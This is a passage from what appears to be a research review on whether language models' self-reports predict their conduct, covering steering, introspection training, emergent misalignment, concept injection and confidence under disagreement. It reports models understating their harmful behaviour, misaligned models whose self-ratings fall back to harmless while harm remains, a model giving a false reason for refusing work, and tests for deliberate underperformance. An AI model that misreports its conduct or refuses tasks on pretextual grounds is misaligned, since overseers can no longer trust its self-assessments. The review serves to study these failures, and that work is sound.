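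Adding almost anything to the activations changes the output a little, so the researchers also injected random directions and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random ones. For example, if random directions shifted an answer by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift would have to exceed 0.35 to count.

They tried nine methods of finding a direction, in four groups. Two methods used instructions for the task, such as telling the model to flip as many cards as possible. Two used only the model's own choices, comparing its activations on game boards where it would flip many cards with those on boards where it would flip few. Three used descriptions of risk-taking people that never mention the task. Two used Big Five profiles that never mention risk.

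The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, all small enough for researchers to inspect and alter internally. The researchers measured behaviour with the card game and a similar game in which the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-reports with the Big Five test and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-reports |
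|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 on the risk questionnaire, 6.9 on the Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The numbers are medians, in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. Directions built from descriptions of people, whether or not the descriptions mentioned risk, changed the models' self-reports but not their behaviour. Their effect on behaviour fell short of the 3.5 threshold in all 40 combinations of method, model and game, even at larger doses. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behaviour every time but barely changed self-reports, while task instructions changed both.

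The directions that changed behaviour also overlapped little, inside the models, with those that changed self-reports. When Kocielnik and colleagues took a behaviour-changing direction and removed everything it shared with the families of self-report directions, it kept more than 90% of its effect. By combining both kinds of direction, they could make reports and behaviour shift the same way or opposite ways.

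### What the steering results can bear

Task instructions seem to be the exception that connects what models say with what they do, though the connection may be weak. The researchers built twelve further directions for surface features, such as task wording and a preference for large quantities, and subtracted them from the instruction direction. Only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer passed the threshold at any dose. The original direction had largely been pushing the models toward bigger numbers. However, taking more risk in these games means choosing a bigger number, so the subtraction may also have removed part of what the researchers were looking for.

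The directions from the model's own choices have a similar weakness. When the researchers applied a direction found in one game to the other, it kept only 7% of its effect. The direction therefore can't represent a general appetite for risk, and may be closer to a judgment that another card is worth taking on this particular board. There is little reason to expect such a direction to change whether a model describes itself as a risk-taker.

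Nobody asked the steered models how many cards they would flip, so their self-reports weren't forecasts of the measured behaviour. A model could play the card game more boldly, report the same general willingness to take risks, and still predict its next move accurately. These experiments show that steering can change how a small model describes its character without changing how it plays a game, and vice versa, but not that a specific self-estimate would fail to reflect a change in behaviour.

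### Decisions that move while the probability stays put

The agreement ratings used in the persona and questionnaire studies might be too vague to track behaviour. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, instead recorded a stated probability alongside a decision for twelve more recent models.

Each model played an analyst whose client wanted to know whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. It could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that nobody can reliably know. Aggarwal counts the last as the right choice because short-term price moves are close to a coin flip. The price rose in half of his 40 cases.

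The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of technical indicators. Meanwhile, the average distance of the stated probability from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

The panels in this comparison contained real data, so Aggarwal ran a separate experiment with invented panels to test whether the information mattered. The models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real figures, and 36.8% when every figure was false. Three Claude models account for most of this rise. Four of the other models never committed, and three nearly always did, whichever panel they saw.

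The gap between 3 and 48 is less surprising for two reasons. First, a small change in belief can flip many decisions, as it did for the contractors in Barkan and colleagues' study. Second, the model counts as committing whenever it chooses to answer. If only answers with a probability at least 15 points from 50% are counted, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the commitments were therefore forecasts such as "55% likely to rise", which a client could reasonably read as undecided.

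The stated probability is also about the market. An auditor could learn from it the model's assessment of the asset, but nobody had asked the model how likely it was to make a call.

Requiring the models to assess the question first also changed their conduct. An instruction to decide, before acting, whether the outcome was knowable cut the commitment rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

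### Placing the results in the four-outcome table

Most of these results fit only roughly into the earlier table of estimates and behaviour, because few of the experiments had the model estimate a rate.

| Change | What the model reported | What it did | Cell | What the report was about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating without answering | Estimates mostly fell | Accuracy stayed about the same | Bottom left | Its success |
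| Expert or layman persona | Confidence followed the role | Accuracy stayed about the same | Bottom left | Its success, or the character's |
| Questionnaire removed before the sycophancy task | No change, because it came first | Gave in far more often | Top right | Its conduct, as agreement with a policy |
| Questionnaire removed before the bias task | No change, because it came first | Almost no change | Top left | Its conduct, as agreement with a policy |
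| Thirty personas | Steadier answers that differed by persona | No matching pattern | Bottom row, column unclear | Its conduct, as agreement with a policy |
| Steering with descriptions of people | Changed | Stayed the same | Bottom left | Its character |
| Steering with the model's own choices | Almost no change | Changed | Top right | Its character |
| Steering with task instructions | Changed | Changed, mostly through surface cues | Bottom right | Its character |
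| Panel of market data | Moved by 3 points | Committed far more often | Top right | The market |

The persona column is ambiguous. The correlation may be missing because the personas did not change behaviour, or because they changed it in ways unrelated to the self-reports.

Only the first two rows contain self-estimates in the strict sense, and both are forecasts of success. The agreement ratings come closest to forecasts of conduct, but they don't include a rate.

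The bottom left cell also supports a weaker conclusion here than in the earlier example, where the model had read a record of its own behaviour. A persona or a steering direction contains no such record, so these estimates moved without evidence. That makes them easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show that the models would misread evidence if they had it.

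## When does a self-report carry real information about the model?

Most of the models in these experiments were not trained to predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to do this, and its results are some of the best evidence that a model can know things about its own behaviour that an outsider can't. Newer models have replaced the ones it used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), but its design is still worth describing in detail.

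### Predicting a feature of the next answer

The test uses pairs of prompts, given to the model in separate conversations. One is an ordinary prompt, such as the start of a list of animals for the model to continue. The other asks the model what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the model actually wrote. They asked about a feature of the answer because a model could reproduce the answer itself just by responding to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

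Other questions were about whether the model's next number would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. These are forecasts of behaviour, but only a few resemble the conduct a safety auditor would ask about.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing their most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. The features to be predicted stayed the same, so a model might be trained on the second character of Wikipedia sentences and tested on the second character of lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

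That improvement doesn't show privileged access, because 30,000 examples would teach an outsider a lot about GPT-4o too. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same examples:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of another model trained on the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

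GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap. More data wouldn't have closed it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

The trained models also learned something about how often they give each answer, although their training examples contained only the single most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, but the examples would include only "a". When the researchers sampled Llama's predictions about lists of animals many times, the spread of predictions came close to the spread of its real answers. The average gap fell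 from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 after the other model's training. Llama improved less on other features.

### Predictions that follow a change

A model might do well on this test by memorising a description of itself. To check for this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how the model answered, but none of the new examples contained questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

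This belongs in the bottom right cell of the earlier table. Luck probably doesn't explain it, because the predictions tracked the behaviour across many prompts.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report its second letter, "u". They didn't test this mechanism, but it would explain why the second model does worse, since GPT-4o can't run Llama's computation.

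It would also explain why the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response. A model writes a story one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it, so it probably can't work out the whole story internally before giving a one-word prediction.

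The researchers also ran a test closer to the pushback experiments, asking the model to predict whether it would change its answer after a question such as "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common behaviour. GPT-4o, after the same training, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Llama's self-reports therefore carried a lot of information about its conduct, but another model trained on the same record could predict that conduct just as well.

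Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changes its behaviour. Binder and colleagues allowed for this by training the second model on the behaviour of the fine-tuned one. They also found almost no improvement on other tests of self-knowledge. They acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants the second character of an answer can just run the model.

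### Tendencies that training put there

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) concerns broader tendencies. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code or make high-risk decisions, and the models could later describe these policies without seeing any examples of them, according to Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026). One such description was "The code I write is insecure" (quoted in Song, Mahowald and Hu, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025).

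A model's description of what its training taught it isn't necessarily evidence of privileged access, because anyone who read the training examples could have written the same description. It could still be useful to someone who has the model but not its training data, or to a developer who hasn't noticed what the data teaches.

Song and colleagues point out that a model's pretraining text may already link unsafe code with people who say they write dangerous code. Fine-tuning on such code could then bring out the matching self-description without the model examining itself. The description would be true, but descriptions produced this way would be less reliable for an unusual combination, such as a model that writes insecure code and always warns the user about it.

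### A model that calls itself harmful

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues produced it in GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to repair each copy by training it on the same questions with correct answers or the same tasks with secure code.

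At each stage, the researchers took three measurements on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). To measure harmfulness, they collected ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts, had GPT-4.1 score them, and kept only the worst score for each prompt. To measure intentions, they had the model choose between a benign and a harmful option in hypothetical scenarios. For the self-rating, the model chose which of two words described it, such as "good" or "evil", in four formats. In one format, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the words.

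| Stage (average of three model sizes) | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their harmfulness, although they saw no examples of their own behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.79 across all 15 models. The ratings concerned the models' conduct and changed in the right direction after both rounds of training.

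The numbers in different columns aren't comparable, though. A harmfulness score based on the worst of ten replies measures how bad a model can get, not how often it misbehaves, and the self-rating doesn't estimate either. Much of the correlation probably comes from large differences between stages rather than small differences between models.

The results for the repaired models are the most worrying. The full-size trivia model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 after the repair. But the average across all three sizes was 0.43, so the two smaller models must have averaged about 0.56, not far below their 0.67 before the repair. The self-ratings of all three averaged only 0.14, so those of the smaller two can't have averaged more than 0.21. The smaller models had gone back to describing themselves as fairly harmless while much of the harm remained.

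### Knowledge or one more symptom?

The misaligned models produced harmful statements about many subjects, and their self-descriptions may simply be more of the same. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the self-description may be a learned behaviour that doesn't involve introspection.

An even simpler explanation for the trivia models is that their training examples all contained wrong answers. A model that would normally call itself helpful will call itself unhelpful once it has learned to answer wrongly, and training on correct answers will reverse this. The full-size model did rate itself worst on "helpful" versus "unhelpful", at 0.89. The code models, whose training didn't involve wrong answers to questions, had far less harmful intentions. But they were also less harmful overall, so this doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

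The scoring method may also have inflated the code models' self-ratings. In two of the four formats, the researchers gave ambiguous replies a neutral 0.5, and these models often produced code or other irrelevant text. If a fifth of a model's replies were ambiguous and the rest were perfectly benign, it would still score 0.10 in those formats. This may partly explain why the repaired code models rated themselves at 0.23 but scored only 0.05 on intentions.

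Several tests would separate knowledge from a symptom:

- Ask the misaligned model the same questions about the original GPT-4.1, about AI assistants in general, and about a children's nurse. If it calls the nurse harmful too, its answer about itself means little.
- Ask it simple facts about itself, such as whether it is a language model. A habit of answering wrongly would show up here.
- Train a model to give dangerous medical advice and sound legal advice, then ask how often its advice in each field is harmful. A model that knew its own tendencies would give a higher rate for medicine, while one that just speaks badly of everything would give high rates for both.

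This objection is weaker for Betley and colleagues' risk-taking models. Liking risk isn't simply bad, so learning to say bad things wouldn't particularly lead a model to call itself bold.

A symptom could still be a useful warning. If a model's self-rating suddenly got worse after fine-tuning, a developer would have good reason to test the model, whatever caused the change. But a good self-rating wouldn't be grounds for skipping the tests, because the smaller repaired models would have passed a check based on self-ratings alone.

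### A comparison with near-identical models

Song and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in models that nobody had trained to have it. They used 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference between two sentences is directly measurable:

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

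The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies. The difference between the log probabilities of the two replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences, is Δmeta, the preference the model reports. If model A has special access to its own preferences, its Δmeta should fit its own Δdirect better than it fits the Δdirect of a similar model B. Some of the comparison models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point.

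On grammar, the correlation between reported and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than those of closely related models, and only about 0.03 better than those of unrelated models. Questions about which word should come next gave the same result, including for nonsense text with no correct continuation. Most of the models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood the questions.

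The researchers also used a regression to check whether a model had any advantage in reporting on itself beyond what similarity predicts. This check is weaker than it looks, because it would find no extra advantage even if model A's reports reproduced its own probabilities perfectly. Those reports would fit model B's probabilities exactly as well as A's own probabilities do, so every pair of models, including A paired with itself, would lie on one straight line with a slope of 1. A perfect self-reporter could still be identified by that slope, but the slope on grammar was only 0.10. The low correlations are therefore better evidence against self-knowledge than the missing advantage is.

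The sample questions are also about English, not about the model. A person who writes "who did you see" every day can mark "whom" as correct on a test without lacking self-knowledge. Asking the models which sentence they would be more likely to write would have tested self-knowledge more directly.

These results conflict less with Binder and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. Song and colleagues tested models without special training, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly before training too. Blandfort and Pawar's models also had no special training, and their self-predictions were no more accurate than their answers to the generic-agent question. It is still unclear what the training adds. Song and colleagues suspect that part of the advantage in Binder and colleagues' experiment reflects how different GPT-4o and Llama are. Repeating the experiment with a near-identical model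 as the rival would show how quickly the advantage shrinks. Some shrinkage is certain, because a perfect copy can run the same computation.

### Detecting a planted concept

All of these studies compare a model's words with its behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) instead compares a model's words with something the experimenter has put inside the model. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used steering to inject a concept such as "dust" into a model while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

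At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept word, so that it couldn't infer the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

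In the experiment that comes closest to testing self-reports about conduct, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply, and in the next turn Claude said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before that reply, Claude said it had intended the word. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. But the claim of intention was false, because Lindsey had written the word both times. A model's report can evidently draw on a trace of its intentions and still be wrong about what it did.

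Later work supports the detection result but casts doubt on the rest. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models noticed injections but often made up what had been injected, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". It explains this as the model detecting something unusual and then inventing the content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that noticing an injection and naming it seem to involve separate mechanisms. Light fine-tuning by another group raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

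Models' reports also depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection, although its middle layers carried clear signs of one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The added context made the reports more accurate, so a flat denial is poor evidence that a model has nothing to report.

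Whether any of this counts as introspection is still disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that the term is hard to define even for people. The more important limit for predicting conduct is that an injected concept is present in the model's activations when it answers, while how often it would give in to a hundred different customers may not be represented there at all. If models mostly detect that something is unusual, they might also be able to report that something is influencing them but not what it will make them do.

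### Preferences and what follows from them

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary conduct, without fine-tuning or injections. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed frontier models which recipient of a donation they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 recipients. They turned the answers into a ranking with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

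They measured behaviour in separate conversations, which removes the main doubt about the same-conversation agreement that Kocielnik and colleagues found.

When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice closely matched their stated preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. When the prompts did not discourage refusals, all five models also refused more often if the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

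These are the highest correlations between self-reports and conduct in any of the studies so far, partly because the two questions are so alike. A model may treat "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" as almost the same question. The advice matched the paired preferences slightly more closely than the models' direct rankings did (0.91 to 0.92), though the direct rankings covered only half of the recipients. The correlations also don't show privileged access, because if all five models like similar causes, one model's preferences would predict another's advice nearly as well.

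The link weakened when the models had to do something other than recommend a recipient. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. For the model with the clearest effect, accuracy was 88.9% versus 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

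Accuracy measures success, but the researchers used it to test whether a model tries less hard for a cause it dislikes. They found no such effect on longer tasks with tools either, though those tests used only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small one.

The models' explanations were less reliable than their preferences. When the money would go to a recipient it ranked low, one model was more likely to refuse a reading question on the grounds that answering would be cheating. The competition was the same for every recipient, so concern about cheating can't explain the difference. An auditor would have learned more about these refusals from the model's ranking than from the reason it gave.

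Two other studies point to the same gap between preferences and action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' stated choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the last round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own winnings.

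### Where to expect an informative report

A model is most likely to have inside information about a narrow property of a single short answer, at least after training, because it may be able to produce that answer internally while it replies. This information is usually of little use, since running the model gives the answer directly. It might be useful for an agent connected to live systems, where a developer would rather ask which command the agent would issue next than let it issue one, but none of these studies tested that case.

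A self-report can also reveal a tendency that recent training introduced. This helps most when the person asking didn't do the training, or when the training had an unintended effect. Comparing the model's answers before and after training is safer than relying on a single answer, since each question format has its own bias. A reported change for the worse is more useful than a reported improvement, because the small GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as mostly harmless after a repair that had mostly failed.

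Self-reports are also more accurate when the question closely resembles the act. Slama and colleagues' models predicted their advice when asked a nearly identical question, and Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their behavior much better from the exact test items than from a description. The question should usually come in a separate conversation, so that it doesn't influence the act. For many acts, though, no question is this close. A model can say in one word which of two charities it prefers, but whether it will break a refund policy may depend on what a customer writes forty messages later.

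## Why do the estimates go wrong?

Models usually understate their harmful conduct, and their estimates barely differ between situations where they misbehave and situations where they don't. Their forecasts of success are mostly too high and often stay high when the work goes badly, although some recent models understate what they know or can do. Researchers have also changed models' self-reports and behaviour independently of each other.

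Five explanations could each account for some of this:

- Stock picture: the model answers from a general idea of AI assistants that it learned from text.
- Own words: its earlier output, sitting in the context, makes it surer of itself.
- Flattering training: training favours answers that present the assistant well.
- Missing rate: no single computation in the model represents how often it does something across many situations, so it produces the estimate and the act separately.
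- Misreporting: the model knows its rate and gives a different one.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A missing rate would explain why an estimate is uninformative, but not why it is too low rather than too high. A stock picture or flattering training could explain the direction of the error. The own-words explanation covers only changes within a conversation.

### A picture learned from text

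A model's training text contains a lot about AI systems, including news, fiction and transcripts of older assistants. When someone asks the model how often it would give in when a user disagrees, it can base its answer on what that text suggests about assistants, without using any information about itself.

If a model bases its estimates on an outdated picture of AI, its answers about "you" should predict its conduct no better than its answers about AI agents in general, as Blandfort and Pawar's controls showed. Different models should also give similar answers even when they behave differently. On PropensityBench, for example, all twelve model entries answered 0, regardless of what they then did. An outdated picture would also explain why Variengien's models underestimated their own abilities.

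This explanation doesn't easily account for the gap between the two questions. A model that only had a picture of assistants should give the same number for "you" as for AI agents in general, but the models gave lower numbers for "you" on the harmful behaviours. The text may contain two pictures, with the wording of the question determining which one the model uses. Assistants describe themselves in policies ("I would not"), while people who write about assistants describe how often they fail. The replies that Blandfort and Pawar collected do differ in this way. But with this addition, the stock picture predicts nearly the same answers as flattering training.

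The stock picture of AI assistants can explain, at most, the estimates of models that nobody has trained to predict themselves. Binder and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to predict themselves better than another model trained on the same examples could predict them, and a general picture of assistants would not give them that advantage. The stock picture also can't explain why bets rise during a debate, since a debater's idea of AI assistants doesn't change between the opening and closing speeches.

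### Hiding a model's answer from it

A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so an answer it has already given may raise its confidence even if it has received no new information since. An experimenter can test this by deleting the answer from the context. This is hard to test in people, because nobody can make them forget what they just answered.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and the model got about three quarters of them right. The researchers computed the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b" instead of asking for it in words, and rescaled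 it to match the model's accuracy on other questions.

They then asked each question again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree with the first answer, disagree with it, or give no answer.

The table shows how often the model changed its answer and how far its final confidence in its first answer was from what Bayes' rule gives for the same starting confidence and advice.

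| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | 85% | 39% | −30 | +9 |

The top row shows the effect of the visible answer alone. When the model could not see the answer, its confidence stayed correct on average, and it changed about one answer in eight because of random variation. It never changed an answer it could see, and it became 21 points too confident. Seeing the answer should not have raised its confidence at all, because the answer came from the same probabilities that the researchers had already measured.

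### Was it attachment or copying?

The model might have copied the answer it saw. To check, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and presented the wrong answer as its own. It changed the planted answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question.

Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the relevant facts were both in the context. The effect remained, and the model changed its answer in 17% of cases when its original answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden.

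In the most telling control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. This is the reverse of what the evidence calls for, because another model's answer is separate evidence and should raise confidence somewhat, while the model's own answer adds nothing. The prompt also mentioned that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which slightly weakens the comparison because it may have given the model a reason to discount that answer.

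### Too much weight on disagreement

The same model that clung to a visible answer also gave in far too easily when the adviser disagreed. Let p be its confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. After the adviser picks the other option, the probability that the first answer is right is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a],

which is below 50% only if p is smaller than a. A model that updates correctly should therefore switch only when the adviser is more reliable than its own answer. Gemma's threshold, measured with its first answer hidden, was much higher:

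| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is right below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

With two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so its advice should have no influence. Gemma still usually dropped answers it was 70% sure of.

Averaged over all adviser accuracies, disagreement moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B also overreacted to disagreement, by factors of 2.4 and 3.4.

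In Gemma, the two errors partly cancelled. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was only 9 points too high, so a test of this condition alone would have made it look fairly well calibrated. In GPT-4o, the overreaction was the larger error. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o gave up 84% of its visible answers, and its confidence in them ended 25 points too low.

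Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But they note that ordinary sycophancy should also make a model give too much weight to agreement, which these models hardly did.

### From factual answers to self-estimates

These measurements concern the model's confidence that a factual answer is right, which is a forecast of success rather than conduct. Still, if a visible answer raises confidence, a model's forecasts should rise as it produces more of its own work. Bets did rise during the debates, and Claude 3 Sonnet estimated its score higher when it answered the questions in the same reply.

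Most of the debaters, however, raised their bets even though their opponent contradicted them in every round, contrary to what the latitude experiment would suggest. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates after results showed that its programs had failed. Debaters have a reason to discount an opponent who disagrees whoever is right, but failed programs are hard evidence. A model's overreaction to an adviser who disputes one answer evidently doesn't carry over to its view of its general abilities.

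Attachment doesn't fully explain the ratings of the finished patches either. It would have made each reviewer favour its own model's work, but Gemini rated GPT's patches higher.

### Neutral follow-up questions

A model's earlier answers also stay in its context when a user asks it to say more. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) predicted that confidence would rise over several such requests. Harshavardhan gave 15 questions each to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, followed by four prompts such as a request to elaborate or to explain the reasoning step by step.

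The models didn't show this rise in confidence. From the first turn to the fifth, Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 points, while GPT's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from five open-ended questions, on which its confidence fell by 9.4 points. On factual questions the models began at 98% to 100% confidence, which left almost no room for a rise.

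This evidence is weak because the sample is small and one of the supposedly neutral prompts asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites doubt. Harshavardhan also reports that the follow-ups disrupted calibration, but those results are probably an artefact of the scoring. When Gemini got the same questions in a new conversation, its calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005, although nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

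The result can still be reconciled with the latitude experiment, because seeing an answer may raise confidence once, with no further rise as the model repeats itself. The debaters also wrote new arguments for their own victory each time, so advocacy is a more likely cause of the rising bets than the mere presence of earlier output.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether agents' overconfidence depends on seeing their earlier confidence scores. Agents working on shopping, household and website tasks stated their confidence at every step, with their earlier scores kept in the context in one version and left out in the other. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks in both versions, so seeing its old scores isn't necessary for overconfidence. However, its earlier actions remained visible in both versions and might have made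 it overconfident.

### Training toward flattering answers

Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Suppose the raters prefer "I would never share a password" to "I would share it about a third of the time". Training will then make the model more likely to give the first answer, even if it doesn't change how often the model shares passwords.

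This predicts that when a question is about "you", a model will give lower estimates for harmful behaviour, higher estimates for desirable behaviour, and unchanged estimates where neither a higher nor a lower answer looks better. Blandfort and Pawar found all three patterns, with DiscrimEval as the neutral case.

But models also answered 0 on PropensityBench when asked about another named model, which they had no obvious reason to flatter. GPT-5 understated its own knowledge, and Variengien's models understated their abilities. Modesty may also make an assistant look good, but an explanation that covers both boasting and modesty predicts very little unless we can say in advance which one people will reward in which setting.

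The flattering shift might also be a general response to the word "you". Cho and Koshiyama (2026) partly tested this in *OptimismBench*. They gave 16 models short stories about everyday uncertainties, such as whether a student will pass an exam or a shop's online sales will become profitable. The models estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. Changing "a person" to "you" moved the results by less than 2 points in the two models tested with this change.

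This suggests that models don't become more hopeful whenever a story is about "you". But it is weak evidence of how they describe their own conduct, because "you" in these stories is a human, such as someone taking an exam or running a shop. The general instructions also told the models that they were outside observers, not participants.

The way Cho and Koshiyama score optimism also limits the test. If s is the estimate for success and f the estimate for failure, their score is

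s − (100 − f) = s + f − 100.

A positive score counts as optimistic, but the formula treats estimates of success and failure alike. A positive score only means that the two estimates add up to more than 100%, as they would if a model gave a high number to whichever outcome the question mentioned. In one comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates averaged about 48% for success and 56% for failure, which counts as optimistic. If the change to "you" had raised every estimate of success by 10 points and lowered every estimate of failure by 10, the score would have stayed the same. So if the 2-point limit refers to this score, the experiment could have missed the shift we would expect from flattering training.

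Their comparison of models before and after chat training is more useful. Chat training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41. Whatever the score measures, chat training can shift a model's probabilities a lot, in a direction that depends on the model family. Flattering training could therefore plausibly cause the errors, but there is no reason to expect every developer's training to push self-estimates the same way. A direct test would ask the same models the questions about "you" before and after chat training.

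### A rate that is nowhere in the model

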